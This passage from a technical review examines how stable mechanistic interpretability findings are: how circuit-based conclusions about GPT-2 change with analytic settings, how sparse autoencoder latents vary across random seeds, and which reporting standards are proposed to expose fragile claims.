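Mahale measured changes in the conclusion directly. Fixed code turned each circuit found in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Each statement records whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

Mahale published the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on this task, which reduced the 18,480 planned specifications to 15,840. No circuit passed the threshold rule in 8,279 of these (52.3%), so the remaining 7,561 produced a statement.

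The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, produce different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For example, suppose ten specifications produce three different statements, which occur 5, 3 and 2 times. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 agree and 62 disagree, so F = 62/90, or 69%. With nine possible statements and many specifications, F cannot exceed about 89%.

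| What the two specifications have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Prompt-sampling seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation operator | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The tiny effect of the seed means that two analysts who differ in their other settings gain almost nothing by agreeing on a seed. Changing only the seed could still change the statement. If each new seed randomly altered every specification's statement, fixing one seed for all of them would leave the flip rate about the same.

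Discarding specifications also affects the headline flip rate, because the threshold rule rejected far more of them under some metrics than others. It rejected only 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness was used in a quarter of the planned specifications but 52% of those that remained. The metric influences the statement more than any other setting, so a more even mix could have produced a different flip rate.

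### "Early layers" or "late layers"

The most common statement (41.1%) was that the circuit is distributed and lies mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and lies mainly in late layers. Regardless of the circuit's size, it lies mainly in early layers in 47.9% of the statements and mainly in late layers in 43.6%. Two randomly chosen specifications therefore disagree about whether the circuit is mainly in early or late layers about 42% of the time.

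Much of the contradiction comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's edges, all led to the same statement. Those with 5,000 edges also agreed with one another. Judging from the counts, the statement was "early and distributed" at both sizes. A third of all the circuits had only ten edges.

For the largest circuits, the label "early" may come from a tie-break rather than from anything the search found. Mahale notes that a random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLPs, so all such circuits must give the same statement. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 13 of these components each. If the code divides the layers into equal thirds and counts components, a circuit that touches all of them has 52 in each third. Listing the early layers first would then be enough to produce the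 label "early".

The conclusion still changes when only circuits of the same size are compared, though the flip rate falls to about 27%. That average includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagree with others of the same size. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, which are small enough to be explanations, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 45% at a fixed size.

Controlling for size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. At a fixed size, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate (27.5%) than random ones (42.3%). When Mahale pooled all sizes, discovered circuits had the higher rate (73.2%, compared with 67.7%), because large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same statement. The discovered circuits carry information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same statement.

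### What a kappa near zero means

If Mahale's circuits all carried out the same computation, the changing statements would describe different routes to one mechanism. To test this, Mahale compared the individual prompts that the circuits got right and wrong. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

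p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. The expected agreement was about 59.7%, so kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This conclusion appears to contradict *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Kappa is a poor guide when both circuits are nearly always right. Suppose each gets 11 of 225 prompts wrong. If they share no errors, they still agree on 90% of the prompts, but kappa is −0.05. It rises to 0.04 with one shared error and 0.14 with two. A few difficult prompts therefore determine kappa, even though either circuit would serve almost equally well.

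Kappa is also uninformative when the circuits perform at chance. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, where choosing between two names at random gives 50%, and their agreement with one another was also at chance level. This suggests that they can't do the task alone, but it isn't evidence about whether two working circuits use the same mechanism.

The intermediate circuit sizes are better evidence for Mahale. Circuits with accuracies of 70–80% would make enough errors for a shared mechanism to show up as difficulty with the same examples, yet kappa did not exceed 0.047 at any size.

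But Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose study supports the view that the variation is harmless, also found some kappas near zero. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. Kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for pairs from different bands. It would be strange for circuits from different bands to share more of their mechanism than circuits from the same band.

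One possible explanation is that the comparison did not always use the same prompts. Circuits from the same band came from different draws, each with its own test set. If the analysis compared the first prompt in one set with the first prompt in another, kappa would be near zero even for two identical circuits. Mahale's prompts also vary by seed, so the same problem could arise there. Computing kappa only for pairs with the same seed and prompt variant would be an easy way to check.

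### Why the two studies may both be right

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Choosing between two names |
| Search method | ACDC | Attribution-based methods |
| What varied | Word frequency and prompts | Seven analytic settings |
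| Edges per circuit | About 390 to 4,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% above 70M parameters | 51–95%, depending on size |

The quality of the circuits may matter most. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their circuits retained most of the model's accuracy, and that removing a circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero. Many circuits that met Mahale's rules could not do the task in isolation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found weak circuits with a similar method, model and task, using EAP to select 5% of GPT-2's edges for several versions of the IOI task. One circuit had a faithfulness of −0.12 on the kind of prompt used to find it but 0.20 on another kind. No circuit in these comparisons scored above 0.42 on any version. Comparing such circuits reveals little about whether the model has one mechanism or several.

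Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed for each model in their main comparison, so their result does not show that variation is harmless when analysts choose different settings. By contrast, Mahale's specifications include different ablation operators and metrics, so some of the 73.2% comes from measuring different things.

A statement about location can also change while the computation stays the same. The copying experiments don't rule out that one of two interchangeable circuits would be labeled "early" and the other "late". Running Mahale's code on the 75 existing circuits would show whether this happens, without new searches.

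### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would run both tasks and both kinds of search on the same model. Pythia-160M is a natural choice because Bayat Makou and colleagues have already studied it and Mahale has preregistered a replication on it. That replication keeps the IOI task and the other settings but uses fewer seeds, so it will show whether the flip rate holds in another model, but it won't test whether the circuits are interchangeable.

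The comparison should include only circuits of similar size that retain, say, 80% of the model's accuracy in an edge-level test. One group of runs would vary only arbitrary choices, such as the prompt sample and the order of heads within a layer. Another would also vary the ablation operator and the metric. Researchers would then test every circuit on the same new prompts, recording its logit differences as well as its right and wrong answers. The logit differences would show how circuits differ even when nearly all their answers are right.

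Two faithful circuits would have similar outputs because both reproduce the same model's behavior, so similar outputs alone would not show that the circuits work the same way. The researchers would also need to change an intermediate value, such as which name appears twice, and check whether the change has the same effect in both circuits. Small models trained to use two separate mechanisms would again serve as a control.

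Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer another test that does not require a description of the mechanism. They create variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to its variants' than to another model's. If not, the two models probably share an algorithm. They calibrated the test on 600 small transformers built to run six known algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort a list and 0.01 between those and the two that count. To use this method on two circuits in one model, researchers would have to treat each circuit as a separate model. They would also have to assume that the altered components are irrelevant, which the experiment is partly meant to test.

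If the circuits respond alike to interventions but the statements made about them still flip, the model has one mechanism and the statements are too sensitive to location. If accurate circuits respond differently even when only arbitrary choices vary, a single circuit is not a reliable account of how the model does the task. If they respond differently only when the ablation operator or metric changes, the disagreement comes from asking different questions, and researchers need to specify which question each statement answers.

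## Random initialisation in sparse autoencoders

The circuits compared so far consist of heads, MLPs and neurons, which stay the same however often an analyst repeats the search. SAE latents can differ between training runs because they come from a second network whose training starts from random weights. A new initialisation seed can therefore produce a different dictionary from the same model and text.

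### The loss and its many minima

An SAE with F latents turns an activation vector h into a sparse code z and then rebuilds it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc determines when latent i becomes active, and column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. In the standard version, σ is a ReLU and the loss adds the L1 penalty to the squared error. In a TopK SAE, σ limits the number of active latents, so the loss needs no penalty.

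A small example shows why training can produce different dictionaries. Suppose a model's activations take only three values, the unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, each on a third of the inputs. The SAE has two latents, can use only one per input and has no offsets. If its latents point along e₁ and e₂, it reconstructs those two perfectly and misses e₃, for an average squared error of 1/3. No dictionary of two latents does better, but several do equally well. The SAE could leave out e₁ or e₂ instead. It could also keep e₁ and point its other latent halfway between e₂ and e₃, which gives a squared error of 1/2 on each.

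If a loss is convex, the midpoint between two minima is also a minimum. This loss is non-convex, because averaging the dictionary (e₁, e₂) with its reverse, (e₂, e₁), and rescaling to unit length gives two copies of the direction halfway between e₁ and e₂, which doubles the error to 2/3. Training moves downhill, so the minimum it reaches depends on the initial weights. Reversing the order of the latents is harmless, but leaving out e₃ instead of e₁ changes what the dictionary contains.

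Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the seed dependence they found to the non-convexity of the training loss, though they add that one might have expected its minima to share more latents.

How much the learned latents vary with the seed also depends on the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared three losses on GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Ordinary ReLU SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations, learned similar latents from different seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final predictions learned quite different ones. When the researchers also trained the SAEs to keep activations in later layers close to the originals, the latents were again similar across seeds.

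### Matching latents between runs

Because the numbering of latents is arbitrary, a comparison begins by pairing them. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average cosine:

M = (1/F) max_π Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions in the two dictionaries. The alternative is to give each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents end up with the same one.

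Suppose two latents from each run have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| A2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both matches meet a cosine threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their cosines total 1.45, compared with 1.43 for the other one-to-one pairing. Only A1's match then meets the threshold. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a third rule, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the most matches that meet the threshold. This rule would pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, and count two matches.

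The choice between the first two rules matters little in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm matched essentially the same share of latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched under the two rules.

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Matches this close are practically impossible by chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given direction. *PhysSAE* (2026) includes a check for chance matches, using random dictionaries of the same size. But beating chance is a low standard, as it was for circuits, because at a cosine of 0.7 about half of a latent's squared length lies outside its partner's direction.

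Matched latents with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model explain matched latents and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The right cosine threshold can differ between models. To decide whether a larger dictionary contained anything new, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but 0.4 for SAEs on a Gemma model.

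### Latents that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.27.

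They then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of being absent from each other run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one run was still falling slowly as the researchers added runs, but appeared to be levelling off above zero.

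For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. In Pythia-160M, the overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then scored how well the explanation distinguished text that activated the latent from text that did not. One latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but an analyst with one dictionary could still miss interpretable latents that a dictionary trained from another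 seed would contain.

A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than independent training would. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that all of these SAEs started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the shared seed.

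### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, enough to estimate how often each latent recurs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. A latent's reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

The mean rate was about 75%, but few latents were near the mean. In one set of results, 52% of latents were stable (a rate of at least 95%) and 10% were unstable (a rate of 5% or less). (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting.) This split explains how so many of Paulo and Belrose's latents could be missing from all eight other runs.

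Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical explanations of unstable latents mentioned fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents responded to phrases such as "so as to" or to groups of related words. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

The researchers measured how much stable and unstable latents matter by removing random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in how often the two kinds are active. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more, so the stable latents carry most of the signal that the SAE captures.

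More training did not eliminate unstable latents. As the training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, their share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE had a larger effect:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
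| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK must work at several sparsity levels at once. The ReLU SAE is the most stable but explains the least variance. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the last TopK SAE and has fewer unstable latents, although it uses more active latents per token.

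Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs agreed more across seeds than standard ReLU SAEs, with an average matched cosine of about 0.80. This may be partly because they averaged over the whole dictionary, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which matched poorly. They also tuned each type of SAE separately and kept the settings with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what an analyst should expect from default settings.

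The effect of dictionary size is also less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's result suggests. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a version of Pythia-160M.

### Why 42% and 75% are not directly comparable

The two headline figures measure similar quantities. The average reappearance rate of a dictionary's latents equals the average share of them that have a match in one other dictionary, which is also what the 42% measures. The figures differ in what counts as a match and in the SAEs used.

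Gerasimov and colleagues match latents by decoder direction alone, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to be similar and to give the same partner. This choice can greatly affect how many latents match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With common training settings, 48% of latents had a decoder partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the stricter definition.

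The experiments also used different models and different sites within them. The Pythia dictionaries were twice as large and were trained on eight times as much text. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the matching rule. Applying the strict rule to the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries would answer this without training new ones.

Paulo and Belrose's other figure, 35%, counts latents that never reappeared in eight attempts. The comparable group in GPT-2 is therefore the unstable latents, at 8–10%, though even these may reappear in a few of the 95 runs.

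### Three directions that span the same space

Unmatched latents do not always mean that a dictionary has lost information. Suppose one run learns three latents along the coordinate axes, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Another run learns three directions that are also at right angles to one another. Their cosines with the axes are:

| Latent in the second run | First axis | Second axis | Third axis | Match at 0.7? |
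|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | No |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0 | Yes |
| (−1, −1, 2)/√6 | −0.408 | −0.408 | 0.816 | Yes |

The first latent counts as missing from the other run because its best cosine is 0.577. The second passes by less than 0.01, so a threshold of 0.71 would reduce the match rate from two-thirds to one-third. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If the new directions are b₁, b₂ and b₃, the first axis equals b₁/√3 + b₂/√2 − b₃/√6, and the other axes are also combinations of the three.

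The two sets differ in how many latents they need to represent a given activation. An activation along the first axis needs one latent from the first run but three from the second, while an activation along (1,1,1) needs three from the first but one from the second. Representing the first axis with the second run's latents also requires subtracting b₃, which an ordinary SAE cannot do because its latent activations are never negative. The axes are therefore the sparser choice if the model's activations usually lie along them. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, neither set is better, and which one an SAE learns may depend on the seed.

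### True units, useful parts or shared subspaces

Researchers disagree about what a latent is, and seed dependence bears on each of their positions differently.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can find true units, which they call atomic features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K concept directions from a long list, and that the concepts occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that this description is then unique in the sense that no other exact description uses fewer concepts per input, and any description with a shorter list must use at least twice as many concepts on some inputs.

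Real dictionaries are shorter than the full list of concepts and only approximate the activations. For this case, they prove that an SAE with m latents and suitable sparsity will recover concept i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the concept occurs, T(m) is the total frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Common concepts should therefore appear in every sufficiently large dictionary, while the seed can affect the rarer ones. In the example with e₁, e₂ and e₃, each concept has a frequency of 1/3 and so does the one left out, so a guarantee for concepts well above the tail covers none of them. The guarantee is also modest for realistic distributions. If frequencies fall with the square of a concept's rank, it covers a number of concepts proportional to √m, although the researchers' simulations recovered many more.

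They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of latents matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%.

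Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling overlap between seeds that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But a larger dictionary can contain more reproducible latents even if a smaller share of its latents is reproducible, as the theory of true units would predict. For example, 42% of 32,768 latents is about 13,800, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, though the second figure comes from a different model.

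Leask and colleagues require true units, which they call canonical, to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Latents unlike anything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

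They also explain why larger dictionaries might merge concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. If training rewards sparsity, it favours the nine combinations, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

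Peng and colleagues reply that such problems arise when an SAE is forced to be too sparse. In one of their tests, the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes, where the SAEs could also use more latents at a time. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at a time. This is a fair answer for that example, but it means that finding the true units depends on choosing the right sparsity (K), which nobody knows for a real model.

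Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose likewise regard latents as a useful but non-unique decomposition. This view fits the differences between seeds, but it does not easily explain why half the latents in GPT-2 recur in nearly every run, since an arbitrary division of the activations would be unlikely to recur so reliably.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are different bases for the same subspaces, like the two sets of three directions above. They support this with a synthetic test in 32 dimensions, using 80 unrestricted true directions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. Latents for the unrestricted directions reappeared in almost every run, but those for directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar planes.

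In GPT-2, the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents explain nearly as much of the variance in another run's unstable latents as in their own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions also worked about as well on other seeds. However, the unstable latents have an effective rank of roughly 450–500 out of 768 dimensions, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would on average contain 59% of the variance of any set of directions. Agreement in the leading directions is therefore better evidence than agreement across the whole subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

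The evidence suggests that many common latents behave like distinct units that appear with any seed. Some of the others probably divide a shared region differently from seed to seed, so a claim about that region would be safer than a claim about any one of its latents.

### The same dictionary with different active latents

Two runs with nearly identical dictionaries can still represent the same activation differently. Suppose both dictionaries contain the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, and each encoder may use two latents. One encoder can represent the activation (2,1) as twice the first direction plus the second, while the other can represent it as the first direction plus √2 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but they share only one active latent.

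Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries. They also measured it in TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. The average matched cosine between seeds was 0.81, but the sets of active latents had an average Jaccard index of only 0.40. Each SAE used 40 latents at a time, so two runs typically agreed on about 23 of them. A high matched cosine is therefore not enough for an analyst who wants to say which latents were active on a particular prompt.

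### Making dictionaries agree

Some remedies restrict the decoder directions that latents can have. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for image models. An ordinary TopK SAE on one such model had an average matched cosine of about 0.5 across four seeds. The archetypal version was about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, which are more consistent than standard SAEs but reconstruct activations less well. A relaxed version, which lets directions move slightly outside the permitted region, matched the reconstruction of standard SAEs. The method may not transfer easily to language, as Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations.

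Ordered dictionaries restrict the role of each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which the first few latents, and then each successively larger initial group, have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible by themselves. This requirement can rule out rotated solutions, because the earliest latents have to capture the most important directions. Numbering the latents without it would only save the trouble of matching them. HierarchicalTopK applies a related idea to the latents active on each input. In the table above, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% at the same sparsity, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

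Another approach is to change the activation function or the weights. Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. On Pythia-160M, this raised the Jaccard index of the active latents from 0.40 to 0.63 but also raised reconstruction error by about 7%. A more powerful encoder almost solved the problem on synthetic data. On Pythia it gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the index to 0.38, so an improvement on synthetic data may not carry over to a real model.

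Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a smaller Pythia model. Among live latents, the share that met the strict definition across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one SAE, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit came from finding a suitable dictionary size. If so, training a smaller SAE from the start might work as well, but they did not test this.

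Pooling uses the variation between seeds instead of trying to prevent it. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, though it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents has a specific effect. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, but a modest number was enough for stable latents to dominate.

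Removing duplicates reintroduces order dependence. The procedure goes through the runs in a fixed order and drops any latent whose cosine similarity with one already kept is 0.7 or more. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. The procedure keeps A and C if A comes first, but only B if B comes first. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report what happens when the order changes, though checking this would take little compute.

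Agreement can also be a direct training target. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes training several SAEs together and encouraging them to learn similar latents. The motivation is that, in data whose true directions were known, latents that were more similar across two SAEs tended to be closer to a true direction, with a correlation of 0.625. However, agreement between the jointly trained SAEs no longer counts as independent evidence, so an analyst would have to repeat the whole joint procedure with new seeds to find out whether the latents are reproducible.

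Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a standard criterion for choosing between SAEs, because interpretations of latents cannot accumulate across studies if every training run requires new interpretations. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but choosing an SAE on consistency alone would favour the ReLU SAE in the table above, which leaves out more of the model's activations than any other SAE listed.

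### Readable latents in an untrained model

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can explain its latents. A transformer with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on such transformers still produce latents with plausible explanations. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to one word or a group of words. The explanation may accurately describe the text that activates the latent, even though the model has learned no computation that the latent could be part of.

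Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents again had high interpretability scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, while interpretability scores did not.

A latent can recur across seeds even if the model doesn't use it. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations gets no information about how later layers use them, so every seed could find a direction that is prominent in the activations but has little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found such a direction, which their ordinary SAE represented faithfully but an SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations did not. Removing random groups of stable latents from GPT-2 showed that they matter collectively, but not whether any particular one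 does.

Testing a single latent requires changing its activation and measuring the effect. Jedryszek and Crook did this for 300 latents from an ordinary TopK SAE, adding each latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. All 300 had a valid explanation, but the text moved towards the explained concept in only 6.3% of attempts, as judged by a language model. Some attempts may have failed because the intervention had a fixed strength, which might not suit every latent.

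## Reporting standards that would expose fragile claims

A paper that presents one circuit or one dictionary usually reports the result of a single set of analysis choices, so readers can't tell whether a different prompt sample, head order or seed would have changed the conclusion. Under several recent proposals, authors would test such alternatives and publish the results.

### A stability bar for circuits

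Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit also repeat the search on bootstrap resamples of the prompts, then publish the resulting circuits' average overlap and the variation in their error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. A circuit that falls short can still be published, but with caveats about its structure. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings, and show how the circuit changes with the ablation.

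Two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges. Two 10-edge circuits reach 0.8 only if they share at least nine edges, and no pair can reach it if one circuit has less than 80% as many edges as the other. Only one of Méloux and colleagues' eight bootstrap averages reached 0.8, and it came from the circuit that probably had a single edge. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the circuit's size and faithfulness.

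The check takes little compute for methods that score every edge before selecting any, because an analyst can store each prompt's scores once and re-average them for every resample. For GPT-2 Small and 1,000 prompts, this means storing about 32 million numbers. Scores from ACDC can't be reused this way, so 100 resamples require 100 searches.

### An acceptance rule for conclusions

Mahale proposes a test of the statement that an author derives from a circuit. The protocol has five steps:

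1. Declare every specification that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the fixed code that turns a circuit into a statement. A language model may not do this job.
3. Run the specifications, and compute the flip rate and π*, the share that produce the most common statement.
4. Accept the statement at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α.
5. Publish π*, the flip rate, the share of specifications discarded under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

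Mahale chose tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, so π* had to reach 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80. On the IOI task, π* was 0.411. For a much coarser statement with only two possible versions, it was 0.729, still below the lowest threshold.

At the loosest tolerance, π* can be as low as 0.80. Two randomly chosen specifications then disagree between 32% and 36% of the time, depending on how the other statements divide the remaining fifth. Mahale's own analysis plan treats a disagreement rate (flip rate) above 20% as a sign of instability, so a statement could meet the tolerance and still count as unstable. At a tolerance of 10%, the flip rate is at most 19%, so any statement that meets the tolerance also passes the flip-rate criterion.

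A provider could also pass by declaring only settings that produce very large circuits. With 5,000 edges or more, π* would apparently equal 1 even for random circuits. The acceptance rule would be stronger if it required the comparison with random circuits that Mahale makes elsewhere in the study.

The protocol is meant for regulators. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must file documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The passages Mahale quotes set no stability test, so the rule is a proposal for judging such filings, not a description of current law.

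### Two explanations of one network

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its findings. They call for a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing studies after publication and post replications, negative results and partial results too small for a paper. Auditing guidelines would develop from these discussions. Software would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn readers when one of them fails. Their precedents include MIAME, a 2001 standard for the minimum information biologists report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence.

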